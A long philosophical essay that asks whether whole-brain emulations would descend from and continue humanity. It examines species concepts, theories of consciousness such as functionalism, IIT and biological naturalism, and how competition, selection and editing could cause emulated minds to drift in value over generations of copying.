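Except on Griesemer's account, the doubts are mostly about the scan and have little to do with the absence of DNA. Doubts about the scan are a problem for emulations because it is their only link to the rest of humanity. Hanson is right that descent in the general theory of selection doesn't depend on DNA, but one can accept this without accepting his example of kicked pebbles, which, like prions, already existed.

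### Whether emulations would belong to *Homo sapiens*

A thing can descend from a species without belonging to it, as humans descend from earlier species of *Homo*. In *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, Rueda (2022) writes that the idea of a species generally includes a common genealogy, similar genomes and the potential to interbreed. Emulations have no genomes and can't breed, so their case for belonging to the human species depends on genealogy.

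The interbreeding concept, which the biologist Ernst Mayr made standard, groups organisms into populations whose members can have fertile offspring together. It would exclude emulations because they would form a population whose members don't interbreed. Individual infertility isn't enough to exclude someone. An eighty-year-old woman can't have children, but she is human because she belongs to a population that breeds. The concept has always had trouble with populations that don't interbreed, including bacteria, so it can exclude emulations from our species without establishing what species, if any, they do form.

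Other concepts define a species as a lineage. *A (Not-so-radical) Solution to the Species Problem* quotes the biologist Leigh Van Valen's definition of a species as a lineage that evolves separately from others and occupies its own "adaptive zone", roughly its own way of supporting itself. Early emulations might not qualify as a separate species, because they would do human jobs and newly scanned people would keep joining them. After the scanning stopped, they would evolve on their own and need electricity and chips where we need food, so by Van Valen's definition they would look like a new species.

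Even if scanning counts as a new way for humans to reproduce, an emulation would not belong to the human species on the philosopher Marc Ereshefsky's account, because it leaves the gene pool. Ereshefsky, whom Piotrowska quotes, argues that organisms in one species can have different reproductive mechanisms but must stay in the same lineage and gene pool.

Being caused by humans isn't enough for membership either. Slater and Clatterbuck, in *A Pragmatic Approach to the Possibility of De-Extinction*, imagine biologists who engineer cold-tolerant elephants from scratch, with long-dead mammoths as their "aesthetic inspiration". The elephants' traits would depend on what mammoths were like, but they arguably wouldn't be mammoths. Ruth's emulation is more closely connected to her than the elephants are to mammoths, because the laboratory worked from her brain rather than from an idea of what she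 was like.

Hull (1978), in *A Matter of Individuality*, argued that a species is a particular historical thing, located in space and time, rather than a class that anything with the right properties can join. According to Extinct's *Of Endlings*, this view now predominates among philosophers of biology. Organisms are parts of their species much as employees are parts of a firm, so they needn't resemble one another. A human baby with startling mutations would be a member of *Homo sapiens*, but a perfect double of Ruth who evolved on another planet would not. The judge's exact mental resemblance to Ruth therefore doesn't count toward her membership in the species.

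The judge's history gives her a stronger case, because an unbroken chain of tissue, images and files connects her to Ruth, and Hull held that reproduction never happens at a distance. But on Hull's view, emulations would most plausibly descend from our species without belonging to it, just as a spin-off is a different firm even if all its founders came from the parent company. That needn't make them matter less, since, as Bostrom argued, a biological species may not match what we have reason to value.

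### Pseudoextinction

Extinct's *resurrection biology part one* (2023) quotes a standard definition of extinction as "the disappearance of a species or the ending of a reproductive lineage." The two usually happen together, but in pseudoextinction a species changes so much over many generations that biologists classify its later members as another species. The old species disappears while its lineage continues. Rueda describes how genetic enhancement could replace *Homo sapiens* with a successor species in roughly this way, and mentions uploading as another proposed route to posthumans.

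In Hanson's scenario, a thousand people would found clans while everyone else carried on. A new line would branch off from ours, which would not be pseudoextinction. If biological humans later died out, that would be an ordinary extinction with a surviving offshoot.

Jared's case, where everyone wakes up inside a computer, comes closer to pseudoextinction because the whole population changes together. But births would stop then, whereas in pseudoextinction they continue throughout. So it would be pseudoextinction only if scanning counts as a kind of reproduction. Torres would call it terminal extinction either way.

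### How far the genes are gone

An emulation would still show the effects of the original person's genes. If those genes helped make the person anxious, or gave them an unusually good ear for music, a faithful emulation would be anxious or musical too. But nobody could work out the person's DNA sequence from these traits.

The DNA sequence would be easy to store separately. A person's two sets of chromosomes contain about six billion bases, which take up 1.5 gigabytes at two bits per base. That is less than a trillionth of the space needed for images of her brain. Strictly speaking, Ruth has no single sequence, because cells pick up mutations as they divide. Godfrey-Smith calculates that two cells whose common ancestor lies 40 divisions back would differ by about 144 point mutations, too few to matter here. Every emulation could keep a copy of its original's genome, and somebody could one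 day use it to grow a child.

Piotrowska argues that whether a resurrected animal belongs to its extinct species depends on how its genes were stored. If chemists build mammoth DNA from a recorded sequence, the DNA contains no part of any mammoth, so the resulting animal isn't a mammoth. If they instead copy surviving mammoth DNA with the polymerase chain reaction, each new double strand keeps one strand of the old, and the animal might be a mammoth.

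The difference between copying DNA and recording its sequence is smaller than it sounds. Thirty rounds of doubling turn one molecule into about a billion, and only two of these contain a strand of the original. A chain of overlaps connects the others to the mammoth, much as psychological continuity can connect two stages of a life that share no memories. Recording the sequence breaks this material chain but preserves the order of the bases, which would give the calf its thick coat. On Godfrey-Smith's account, growing a child from Ruth's recorded sequence could be another case of formal reproduction.

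Piotrowska cites the philosopher Alastair Gunn, who found it odd that a species could go extinct the moment someone erased a disk. It is odd, but if frozen cells are all that remains of a species, it could also go extinct when someone unplugs a freezer.

Sharing a genetic sequence doesn't make someone a parent, as identical twins show. Piotrowska (2017) reports wide agreement on this in *Is 'Assisted Reproduction' Reproduction?* The child would descend from Ruth because its sequence came from hers.

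### When machines raise the children

Suppose that a plague kills every human and there are no emulations. Years later, machines thaw some frozen embryos, bring them to term in artificial wombs and raise the children. A few of the children came from Ruth's eggs. They are her genetic descendants and satisfy both of Griesemer's requirements, but they remember nothing of her life. Ordinary children don't remember their mothers' lives either, but they are raised by people who knew the previous generation, while these children have only the machines.

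Some philosophers would deny that the children belong to our species. Slater and Clatterbuck quote Hull's claim that an extinct species "can never come into existence again". Piotrowska reports that Julien Delord applies this even to offspring from frozen eggs and sperm. Siipi and Finkelman (2017), in *The Extinction and De-Extinction of Species*, describe a related view that revived animals are copies of the original species, not members of it.

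Gunn's example of annual plants counts against this. Every plant dies in the autumn and only the seeds survive the winter, yet nobody thinks a new species evolves each spring. Slater and Clatterbuck cite a much longer gap, in which researchers grew fertile plants of *Silene stenophylla* from fruit tissue that had lain in the Siberian permafrost for 30,000 years. They also answer a worry about upbringing by pointing out that an elephant raised in a zoo behaves differently from a wild one but is still an elephant.

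The view that extinction is final also makes membership depend on irrelevant facts. Suppose one hermit survived the plague in a remote valley and never met the children. On this view, the children belong to the species if he was still alive when the first of them was born, because the species had not yet died out, but not if he died the day before. It is hard to believe that their membership depends on when he died.

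| Criterion | Only emulations remain | Machines raise children from frozen embryos |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic descent | No | Yes |
| Psychological continuity with earlier people | Yes, if the scans worked | No |
| Griesemer's reproduction | No | Yes |
| Godfrey-Smith's reproduction | Borderline at the scan, then yes | Yes |
| Interbreeding | No | Yes |
| Hull's historical individual | Probably an offshoot | No by Hull's own rule, yes if embryos keep the species going |

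These children would clearly be human, so humanity can last without psychological continuity. Such continuity may still make emulations descendants of a kind, though not members of the species. Genetic descent seems to be enough for membership, but it preserves little else. The children would have no language and no knowledge of Ruth unless the machines taught them.

Griesemer's requirement of shared matter would separate a child who grew from a frozen embryo from one whose DNA chemists had built from a file, even if the two were as alike as twins. That makes shared matter look less important than he supposed. Of the three accounts of reproduction, only Godfrey-Smith's could cover both children and the copied emulations, but it does so by setting very weak conditions. The interbreeding criterion easily separates the two populations, but it doesn't consider the emulations' memories.

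The two futures could also be combined. If the judge survived the plague, she could raise a child from one of Ruth's embryos. The child would have Ruth's genes and would learn to talk from someone who remembered Ruth's mother. If somebody later scanned the child, and her emulation raised another child from her stored eggs, the family would alternate between bodies and emulations, as ferns alternate between their two forms. Scanning would then no longer be a one-way step. However, the genes would be passed on through frozen embryos and eggs, and memories would pass only from each person to her own emulation.

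## Whether an emulation would be conscious

If the emulated judge raised a child from one of Ruth's embryos, she would sing to the child and tell her about Ruth's mother. But if the judge had no experiences, nobody would enjoy the child's company or miss Ruth. A world of such emulations would still have human work, jokes and quarrels, but nobody would experience them. Caplan would then be right that emulations are no consolation for losing humanity.

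This section uses "conscious" in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's sense, in which a being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. The judge could lack consciousness and still descend from Ruth, so consciousness matters less to whether emulations are descendants than to whether anyone should be glad to have them as descendants.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers also uses the gradual replacement of a person's neurons to argue that an emulation would be conscious. Because each artificial part does exactly what the neuron it replaces did, the person's behavior never changes. If she said at the start that she was conscious, she will still say so when no biological neurons remain. By then, her consciousness must have vanished suddenly, faded or stayed.

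If a patient's consciousness vanished suddenly while surgeons replaced her neurons one by one with artificial ones, then replacing one particular neuron ended it. Surgeons could instead replace that neuron in ten smaller steps. Either her consciousness would fade over those steps, or one tiny part of a neuron would make the difference between a full mental life and none, which is very hard to believe.

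If her consciousness faded, she might at some stage see only in black and white while describing a red sunset and sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. She would be badly wrong about her own experience even though her brain was working normally. Chalmers finds this implausible too, and concludes that she would stay conscious. In his view, consciousness depends only on how a system's parts affect one another, so an emulation made from a sliced brain would also be conscious, whether or not it was the same person.

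The philosopher Ned Block objects that Chalmers's argument assumes its conclusion. If consciousness depends on biology, it would change as the neurons were replaced, and the person might not notice the change. Some people who go blind through brain damage do insist that they can see, but they also walk into furniture, whereas the person in Chalmers's story would pass every eye test.

Other critics doubt that perfect replacements are possible. Seth, a neuroscientist, writes in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that the replacement argument "fails at its first hurdle". In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he gives the example of nitric oxide, a signalling molecule. It spreads freely through cell membranes, so an artificial neuron would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to prevent a build-up of harmful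 chemicals.

This is a serious problem for artificial neurons in a living brain, but less of one for an emulation. Software has no waste to clear and only needs to make the simulated neuron fire when the real one would have. The page for Alex O'Connor's interview with Seth, *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, points out that this might require simulating the cell's metabolism too. That would take much more computing power, and the emulation might only be approximate, but it isn't obviously impossible.

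Some biological naturalists, who think consciousness depends on biology, may accept the principle behind Chalmers's argument. According to course slides from Sorbonne Université, Godfrey-Smith denies that two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, yet differ in whether they are conscious. He thinks what a brain does depends on what it is made of, so he and Chalmers disagree largely about whether a computer could do everything a brain does.

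### Searle and the simulated rainstorm

The philosopher John Searle argued that simulating a process doesn't produce it. A simulated rainstorm doesn't make the computer wet, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulated brain to be conscious. In his best-known example, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. His answers are perfect, but he doesn't understand them. Searle also held, as *Consciousness and Automated Reasoning* (2020) recounts, that information, unlike consciousness, depends on an observer. In his view, the numbers in an emulation would represent a person's neurons only because somebody interpreted them that way, while the person is conscious regardless of how anyone interprets her brain.

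But some simulations do what they simulate. A commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator really adds. So the rainstorm comparison doesn't settle much until we know whether consciousness is more like getting wet or adding. Seth accepts that if computation were enough for consciousness, a simulation would be too, but he doubts that computation is enough.

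In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) reply to Searle in detail. They agree that an observer's interpretation of a machine's states as a brain's is not enough. They require the states to be real differences within the machine that affect what it does next, and to change as the brain's states would under all the relevant inputs, which rules out a rock that someone has merely labeled as a mind.

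Kanai and Ma's earlier theory used only inputs and outputs to decide whether two internal states *x* and *y* were equivalent. They were if *b*ₓ(*w*) = *b*ᵧ(*w*) for every sequence of inputs *w*, where *b*ₓ(*w*) is the output that follows *w* when the system starts in state *x*. By that standard, a gigantic lookup table of Ruth's responses could be equivalent to Ruth. Kanai and Ma now also compare what happens inside a system when someone interferes with its parts, so a table that gives the same responses through different internal workings doesn't qualify, and neither does a film of a brain or a connectome stored in a file.

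They prove that if consciousness depends only on this internal causal organization, anything with the same organization as a conscious brain is also conscious. As they admit, this follows almost immediately from the premise. A second result covers imperfect copies, which all real emulations would be. If the emulation's organization differs from the brain's by less than ε, and a difference in organization never changes experience by more than *L* times its size, then their experiences differ by less than *L*ε. Nobody knows how large *L* is, and if it is huge, a small error in the scan could change the emulation's experience a great deal.

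Kanai and Ma leave open whether an ordinary computer could have the right organization. Their reply doesn't show that Searle's conclusion is false, but it shows that calling something a simulation isn't enough to establish that conclusion.

### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) gives a more specific reason to doubt that an emulation would be conscious. Tononi and his colleagues start from features of experience, such as its unity, and try to work out what a physical system would need in order to have them. They conclude that a system is conscious if its parts affect one another in a way that can't be reduced to what they do separately, and if no overlapping system is more integrated. They call the amount of integration Φ.

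According to integrated information theory, whether a computer is conscious depends on its hardware, not on the program it runs. In *Consciousness* (2014), Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch considered a computer that simulated a brain down to its synapses. They suspected that it would break up into many tiny systems with low Φ, the theory's measure of integrated information, because each element in a digital circuit connects to only a few others. The computer might then have many faint, brief experiences, each at the speed of its clock, but none of them would belong to the emulated person.

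Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, tested this reasoning on pairs of systems made of simple on-off units, in which one system was a basic computer that perfectly simulated the other. According to IIT, the two could do the same things without having the same experience, and this held whatever the simulated system did. Albantakis (2025) explains in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* that exact calculations are possible only for very small networks. Applying the result to a whole brain therefore means extrapolating a very long way.

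Integrated information theory does not require a conscious system to be biological. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain with a physical causal structure very similar to ours would be as conscious as we are. Under the theory, the same scan could produce a conscious emulation on one machine and an unconscious one on another, depending on each machine's causal structure. If a clan of emulations moved to cheaper hardware, its members might stop being conscious but go on talking as before.

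Critics think this makes IIT untestable. They argue that if replacing a system's mechanisms could remove its consciousness without changing its responses, no experiment that relies on responses could show that the mechanisms matter (the "unfolding argument"). Albantakis replies that healthy adults can check their reports against their own experience. That helps researchers test the theory on people, but it doesn't let anyone check what the theory implies about an emulation.

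Kanai and Ma question whether hardware elements are the right units for analyzing a computer under integrated information theory (IIT), since some combination of elements might better capture how the machine organizes itself. IIT also holds that a system can be conscious at only one level of detail. If it could be conscious at several, an emulation might be conscious at the level of its simulated neurons, regardless of whether it was conscious at the level of its circuits. Kanai and Ma argue that the case against emulations depends on this restriction, but they don't claim to have refuted it.

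### Whether consciousness requires life

Seth holds that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He starts from the theory that perception is the brain's best guess about what is causing its sensory signals. Some of these guesses are about the body itself, such as its heartbeat, and serve mainly to keep it alive. This would explain why emotions feel good or bad. Each neuron also keeps itself alive by constantly rebuilding its own parts. Seth sees no point where the living material stops and a separate program begins, so he suspects that experience depends on the whole process of staying alive.

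Seth also argues that an algorithm is the same whether each step takes a microsecond or a million years, whereas living things must resist decay continuously and experience seems to flow. This matters for Hanson's ems, who would run fast while they worked and slowly in retirement. A functionalist, who thinks that organization is what matters for consciousness, could say that a slow em has the same experiences as a fast one over a longer time, while Seth would doubt that an em has any experiences at either speed.

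Seth's account of why our experience is so closely tied to our bodies is plausible, but it doesn't follow that all experience must be tied to a body. The judge could have a simulated heart that raced when she was afraid. In Hanson's economy, she would also have to earn her hardware costs or stop running, which gives her something like a stake in her own survival. But her circuits wouldn't rebuild themselves as cells do, and Seth would need to explain why that difference matters so much. He concedes that life needn't be carbon-based and that he may be "wrong altogether".

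Sympathetic critics also dispute the details. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological view but thinks its heavy reliance on prediction is probably a mistake. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, suggests that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things.

Another argument for the biological view, from a keynote abstract at ESPP (2026), a philosophy and psychology conference, is that brains save energy by relying on the properties of their material, so the material must matter. Brains may work this way, but that is weak evidence that a digital version that used more energy would feel nothing.

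### Emulations and AI systems on the same computer

The table assumes that a faithful emulation and an AI system run on the same conventional digital computer. It includes global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely among its specialized processes. Some researchers think any system with such a workspace would be conscious, and the table uses that reading.

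| Theory | Emulation | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Conscious | Conscious only if it has the right organization |
| Global workspace theory | Conscious, because it copies the brain's workspace | Conscious only if it has a workspace |
| Searle's view | Not conscious | Not conscious |
| Integrated information theory | Almost no consciousness, and none of it the emulated person's | Almost no consciousness, whatever the program |
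| Consciousness requires life | Not conscious | Not conscious |

Theories that tie consciousness to biology or to physical structure exclude both emulations and AI successors. Someone who rejects AI successors because they believe computers can't feel anything should therefore reject emulations for the same reason.

Under functionalist theories, an emulation has a stronger claim to consciousness than other AI systems because it copies the organization of a brain that we know was conscious. Engineers of other AI systems would have to supply the right organization themselves, by design or by luck, and there is no agreement on what it is. Albantakis notes that even global workspace theory has no clear set of necessary and sufficient conditions for consciousness. An emulation could avoid this problem by copying everything in the brain, including whatever turns out to matter. A crude emulation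 would lose this advantage if it left out something that consciousness requires.

Hoel (2025) argues in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* that consciousness requires continual learning. A faithful emulation would learn as the original did, but one with fixed synaptic strengths might not meet this requirement, just as Hoel argues language models do not.

### What evidence could help

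Albantakis expects progress to come from testing theories on people rather than from building better machines. IIT predicts, for example, that neurons can contribute to experience while they are silent, and that changing the connections between neurons can change experience even if their activity stays the same. Researchers are already testing the first prediction. A positive result would support IIT, but functionalists might be able to explain it too, since a brain's organization can include what a silent neuron would do if stimulated.

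Seth suggests measuring whether activity at one level of the brain determines what happens next at that level, or whether finer details matter. If the firing of neurons were enough to predict later firing, metabolism would look less important and his case would be weaker. Otherwise, an emulation would need more detail. The fly model's trouble with Usnea, the cell type that may work through neuropeptides, is a small hint that wiring and firing aren't always enough. But these measurements concern what brains do, so someone could accept the results and still disagree about which systems have experiences.

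Asking the emulation wouldn't settle the matter. When Ruth said that she was conscious, processes in her brain produced the words. A perfect emulation would copy those processes and say the same thing, and every theory in the table is compatible with that. The emulation's report would still be better evidence than a language model's, which could come from imitating what people have written about their experiences. But how much better depends on whether the copied processes are enough for experience, which is the point in dispute.

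An unexpected report would be more informative. If the judge decided cases as well as ever but said colors had disappeared, the scan or the model must have missed something.

Chalmers predicts that most people will stop doubting that emulations are conscious once friends and relatives with partly artificial brains behave normally, and he is probably right about what people will believe. But Seth warns that a machine's appearance of consciousness may be like the visual illusion in which two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them. Ruth's brother, talking to the judge about their father's funeral, would find it almost impossible to believe that she felt nothing, even if that were true.

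## Whether emulations would stay human over many generations of copying

Ruth's brother would recognize his sister in the judge because a laboratory made that emulation directly from Ruth. He might recognize much less of her in an emulation made a hundred rounds of copying later, but copying errors need not be the cause. A computer can check that two files are identical before anyone runs the second one, and *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) points out that such checks could reduce copying errors to almost nothing. If the laboratory saved the judge on her first morning, someone could start her again centuries later with every memory intact.

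Emulations would change because of what they and people did between one copy and the next. Companies would choose whom to scan. The emulations would learn different things and form different habits, and someone would decide which ones to copy. Engineers could also edit the brain model.

### Copying the most docile people

The choice of originals could make emulations as a group very different from humanity before any copying began. If companies want only a thousand originals from eight billion people, they can require a trait that one person in a million has and still find eight candidates for every place. Each emulation would be within the human range, but the population would be unlike any that has existed.

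Caplan expects employers to select for docility. He asked why they wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. In a later post, he predicted that most emulations would be "effectively slaves with little human personality." He thinks that, apart from law and morality, employers refrain from treating workers as slaves only because they don't know what each worker can do. With emulations, they could find out by running a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, then demand the same performance from all the others on pain of torture. They would have little reason to fear a rebellion, because they would have bred the workers for docility, as farmers do with animals.

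Hanson replied that the most productive people alive today are the best guide to whom employers would copy, and that the ones he knows are nothing like robots. He had used dozens of articles on what makes workers productive, and none of them favored robot-like workers or tortured slaves. When Caplan checked claims from five random pages of *The Age of Em*, Hanson counted 12 disagreements among 19 usable verdicts and traced six of them to Caplan's belief in docile ems.

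Hanson has the better evidence, but it comes from labor markets where workers can quit. An employer today may put up with a brilliant worker who hates taking orders because she could leave for a competitor. A person choosing whom to scan could hold out for someone nearly as brilliant who never complained. Some selection for docility therefore seems likely, though perhaps much less than Caplan expects.

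A docile emulation would still be as human as the docile person it came from. Hanson notes that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and that workers in rich countries now accept more open ranking than most foragers or farmers would have. We have no trouble understanding any of these people. Caplan's comparison with farm animals is more worrying, because after catching the calmest wild cattle, farmers kept breeding from the calmest calves for thousands of years.

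### How quickly a small advantage spreads

Suppose that 1% of emulations have some trait, such as a willingness to work without breaks, and that in each generation people make 5% more copies of each emulation with the trait than of each one without it. The ratio of emulations with the trait to those without it starts at 1 to 99 and grows by 5% a generation, so after *n* generations it is 1.05ⁿ/99. The change would be easy to overlook at first, since only about 10% of emulations would have the trait after 50 generations. Half would have it after ln 99 / ln 1.05 generations, or about 94, and 99% would have it after about 188.

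| Copying advantage per generation | Generations from 1% to half | Time at 25 years a generation | Time at one week a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 462 | About 11,500 years | About 9 years |
| 5% | 94 | About 2,350 years | About 1.8 years |
| 20% | 25 | About 630 years | About 6 months |

Hanson argued in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that human values evolve, but too slowly to keep up with how fast the world now changes, because a few centuries is only about a dozen generations. Fast, cheap copying could make the evolution of values a powerful force again.

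Biological humans can differ in fertility by far more than 5%. Bostrom cites a study in which Roman Catholic women had about 20% higher reproductive fitness than women of other religions. But people leave their parents' church, and each child mixes the genes of two parents, so even a large advantage may not spread a trait widely. A copy inherits its predecessor's whole mind, so the calculation fits emulations better than biological humans.

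Emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would live through about 19 years in a week, so a week is a reasonable length for one of their generations. They would experience about 1,800 years before the trait reached half the population, so the change would seem sudden only to biological humans.

The emulations would therefore have time to notice the change and object to it. The blog post *ems evolve* (2017) considers waiting until unwanted emulations make up perhaps 1% of the population before suppressing them. With a 5% advantage and weekly generations, they would take another 49 weeks to grow from 1% to 10%, which is a long time for fast minds. Detecting unwanted emulations would be difficult, because some authority would have to inspect almost any software and understand it well enough to find shortcuts that its owner wanted to hide.

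The example also assumes that the advantage of docile emulations stays constant. If employers needed some workers who argued back, docile emulations would lose their advantage as they became common, and the population might settle at a mixture of the two.

### Groups whose members accept deletion

Competition might also favor a willingness to be deleted for the good of one's clan. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) calls a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Hanson's spurs also accept being ended, but Shulman explains why groups of such workers might take over the whole economy.

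Shulman's argument starts from the fact that people's output varies a great deal with fatigue, distraction and boredom. A company could save an emulation at its best moment, start a copy from that state whenever a short task came up, and delete the copy when it finished. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. The company could also teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, use the best one as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. Both practices require emulations that cooperate in their own deletion, and emulations that cared mainly about themselves would try to escape.

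If wages barely cover the cost of hardware, a group that is even modestly more productive can outbid the others for computers, and emulations that can't pay stop running. A government could ban the practice, but if economies doubled every few weeks, the country would soon fall behind any rival that allowed it. Shulman also imagines a war in which striking first destroys the enemy but retaliation kills 90% of the attackers. Self-concerned people would regard that as a disaster, but a superorganism could replace its dead from saved states, so the loss would be no worse than the deletions it makes on an ordinary day.

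Shulman doesn't think emulations would need unusual beliefs to accept dying when their copies would survive. Some might agree with Parfit that a nearly identical copy preserves what matters in survival. Others might resemble a soldier who would die for her country, and who might do it many millions of times if other copies could take over her projects. Emulations would also have a reason to strengthen this willingness in their own copies, since one that cared equally about two copies of itself would want them to care equally about each other.

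A superorganism's methods would prevent drift, even though it sounds less human than a population of docile workers. Every worker would start from the same saved state and be deleted before experience had changed its values much. After thousands of generations, the workers might still be closer to their original than a long-lived emulation would be to its own.

Shulman doubts that groups in free competition would keep their saved states unchanged. A group that fell slightly behind could lose its livelihood, so every group would feel pressure to try edits that raised output but risked insanity or changed values. He suggests shaping the character of early emulations through careful selection and testing, so that the groups that grow from them have better values to preserve.

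### Editing the brain model

Edits could take a mind outside the human range. Hanson thinks ems might accept changes that suppress sexual desire, because sex takes time and they don't need it to reproduce. Alexander expects this "about ten minutes after" the em era begins, and expects worse changes to follow. Employers could apply the effect of a stimulant to selected parts of the brain, so that workers' attention never wandered, and could take control of the circuits that make things feel rewarding. Researchers would learn quickly, since they could run trials on thousands of copies and reload any that died. Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between a world of such workers and an economy with no people in it.

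In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson answered that Alexander underestimates how useful our mental habits are. Breaks seem to make people more productive, a wandering mind can find hidden problems, and love and sex help people form alliances. These traits helped our ancestors compete, so he expects engineers to repair and repurpose them more often than remove them. He adds that Alexander, who writes long essays on top of a full-time job as a psychiatrist, is the sort of worker an em economy would copy with little change. This is a good reply to the claim that edits would remove ems' human traits at once. But Hanson says he isn't offering "any long term assurances," and traits that are useful now may become a hindrance as the economy changes.

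Intelligence is probably the trait people would most want to increase, and selecting for it could shift values by accident. Nobody understands the brain well enough to raise intelligence without changing anything else. Engineers might instead make many small random changes, test the resulting emulations, and copy the ones that scored highest. A change that made an emulation cleverer and slightly more callous would pass the test. After many rounds, the emulations could be brilliant and have values that nobody chose.

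Leaving longer gaps between rounds would give the improved emulations time to work out how to prevent further drift, and stopping after a modest gain would limit the damage. But both precautions would require restraint from everyone able to run such a program, and the people most likely to run one might also be the least cautious. Most random changes to a brain do harm, so anyone who tried this on themselves would have to accept creating many damaged copies. Early volunteers for destructive scanning would presumably also have a high tolerance for risk.

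The engineers could also test the copies' values. Shulman describes putting copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations. That would catch many changes, but only the kinds someone had thought to look for.

Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, replies more generally that he expects engineers to look mainly for changes that make ems more productive in the jobs and relationships they already have. He writes that "most modifications are likely to be small," so minds, jobs and social relations would change gradually together. He thinks the resulting future would resemble today's people and institutions more than one reached by a direct jump from humans to conventional robots.

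He is probably right about the individual steps, but small changes can add up to a large one if competition keeps favoring the same direction. If each edit preserves 99.9% of what we value in a mind, only about 37% is left after a thousand edits. *ems evolve* describes the temptation to keep making such edits. If you could double everything else you care about by giving up a millionth of what you value in a mind, you would probably accept, and then you would face the same offer again. A single step that removed something important, such as consciousness, would be easier to resist, provided that people could see what they were about to lose.

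### What competition might remove

Bostrom describes two possible outcomes of these steps. In the first, emulations hand over more and more of their thinking to specialist modules. An emulation might buy arithmetic from one company and eloquent speech from another, and eventually let a certified program make its personal decisions. More efficient emulations would outcompete those that preferred to think for themselves. The modules might work best in combinations quite unlike a human mind, and perhaps none of these combinations would be conscious, in which case the society could be enormously rich but "there would be nobody there to benefit from it."

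In the second scenario, the workers stay conscious but lose nearly everything that makes life worth living. Humor, games, art, friendship and love were useful to our ancestors, partly because some of them advertise qualities that are hard to fake, as a peacock's tail does. Much of this display serves to attract mates, and emulations wouldn't need mates to reproduce. An employer could pay an auditor to inspect an emulation's mind and find out how clever it was, instead of judging by its humor. The best-paid work might be nonstop drudgery to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

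Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome. He wants to undermine the belief that evolution will continue to produce good things because it has so far. He also suggests a defense that only emulations could use. Before accepting an edit, an emulation could appoint a copy of itself to watch over the result, with the power to reverse the edit if the copy thought it was for the worse.

This would protect emulations that wanted protection. But some people alive today would happily upload, multiply, and give up their leisure to multiply faster, and their copies would spread. Bostrom concludes that if competition leads to these outcomes, someone would have to change what succeeds, for example by taxing outsourced thinking and subsidizing the kinds of mind we value. Only a "singleton," a single top-level authority such as a world government or a stable alliance, could do this without falling behind rivals.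 Shulman thinks superorganisms would make a singleton easier to create, because copies of one trusted emulation could staff its police force, though he admits that they could defend a permanent tyranny as easily as a liberal constitution.

### Whether our ancestors would find us strange

Hanson warns that our descendants will differ from us as much as we differ from our ancestors, whose strangeness he thinks historical fiction hides. This comparison can also reassure people alarmed by how much emulations might change. We continue the humanity of medieval peasants despite our differences from them, and by the same reasoning later emulations could continue ours.

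Caplan thinks human nature has been largely constant. He finds Shakespeare's characters more credible than those in modern fiction, and Roman historians more sensible than modern ones. He quotes the Roman playwright Terence: "I am human, I consider nothing human alien to me." Hanson replied that this was "a tiny point in the introduction" to his book, and that Caplan has read so much history that fiction misleads him less than it does most people.

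Both could be right, because Hanson was writing about habits and attitudes, which can change a great deal while the underlying motives stay the same. But Caplan's only evidence is his own reading, and the surviving old books probably make the past look more familiar than it was, because later readers preserved the ones that still made sense to them.

If Caplan is right, Hanson's reassurance is weaker than it looks. Terence died about 87 generations ago, nearly as many generations as the trait in the example needs to reach half the population. If human nature has hardly changed since then, our ancestors differed from us mostly in their customs, and there is no historical example of people whose basic motives changed and who still continued humanity. If human nature has changed a lot, there is such an example, and it supports Hanson.

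Even if human nature has been constant so far, that gives us little reason to expect it to stay constant in emulations. It may have lasted because people reproduced slowly, mixed their genes and couldn't edit their minds. *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) lists several such limits that technology could remove, including our inability to become Bostrom's mindless outsourcers. Caplan can therefore consistently believe both that human nature is constant and that employers could breed it out of emulations.

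### When descent stops counting as continuation

We can't use psychological continuity to determine when a line of emulations has stopped being human. Each copy begins exactly like the emulation it came from, and each small edit leaves most of the mind in place. An overlapping chain could therefore connect the person originally scanned to a descendant that is a worker with no friends, no sense of humor and no interest in anything except its task.

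Connectedness to the original person fades along the chain of copies, but an emulation can lose it and still be human, because being human has never depended on inherited memories. An emulation with several thousand years of its own experience might remember nothing of Ruth's life and still fall in love, hold grudges and laugh at jokes.

Ordinary evolution has the same problem. An unbroken line of parents and offspring connects us to fish that lived nearly 400 million years ago. No parent in that line had young of an obviously different kind, but nobody thinks we carry on the fishes' way of life. Biological humans could also evolve into something we would not value, though more slowly. So a line of descent through either genes or memories can stop counting as a continuation of humanity once its minds are no longer roughly human.

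"Roughly human" has no sharp boundary, but Caplan's reading suggests a test. If emulations ninety generations after Ruth's novelist could read her books and recognize the characters' motives as ones they might have themselves, they would have a good claim to continue humanity, even if they thought the characters lazy. Predicting what the characters do wouldn't be enough, since a clever mind could do that without sharing any of their feelings. Emulations that couldn't see why anyone would want a day off or refuse an order would still descend from Ruth, but they would have little claim to continue humanity.

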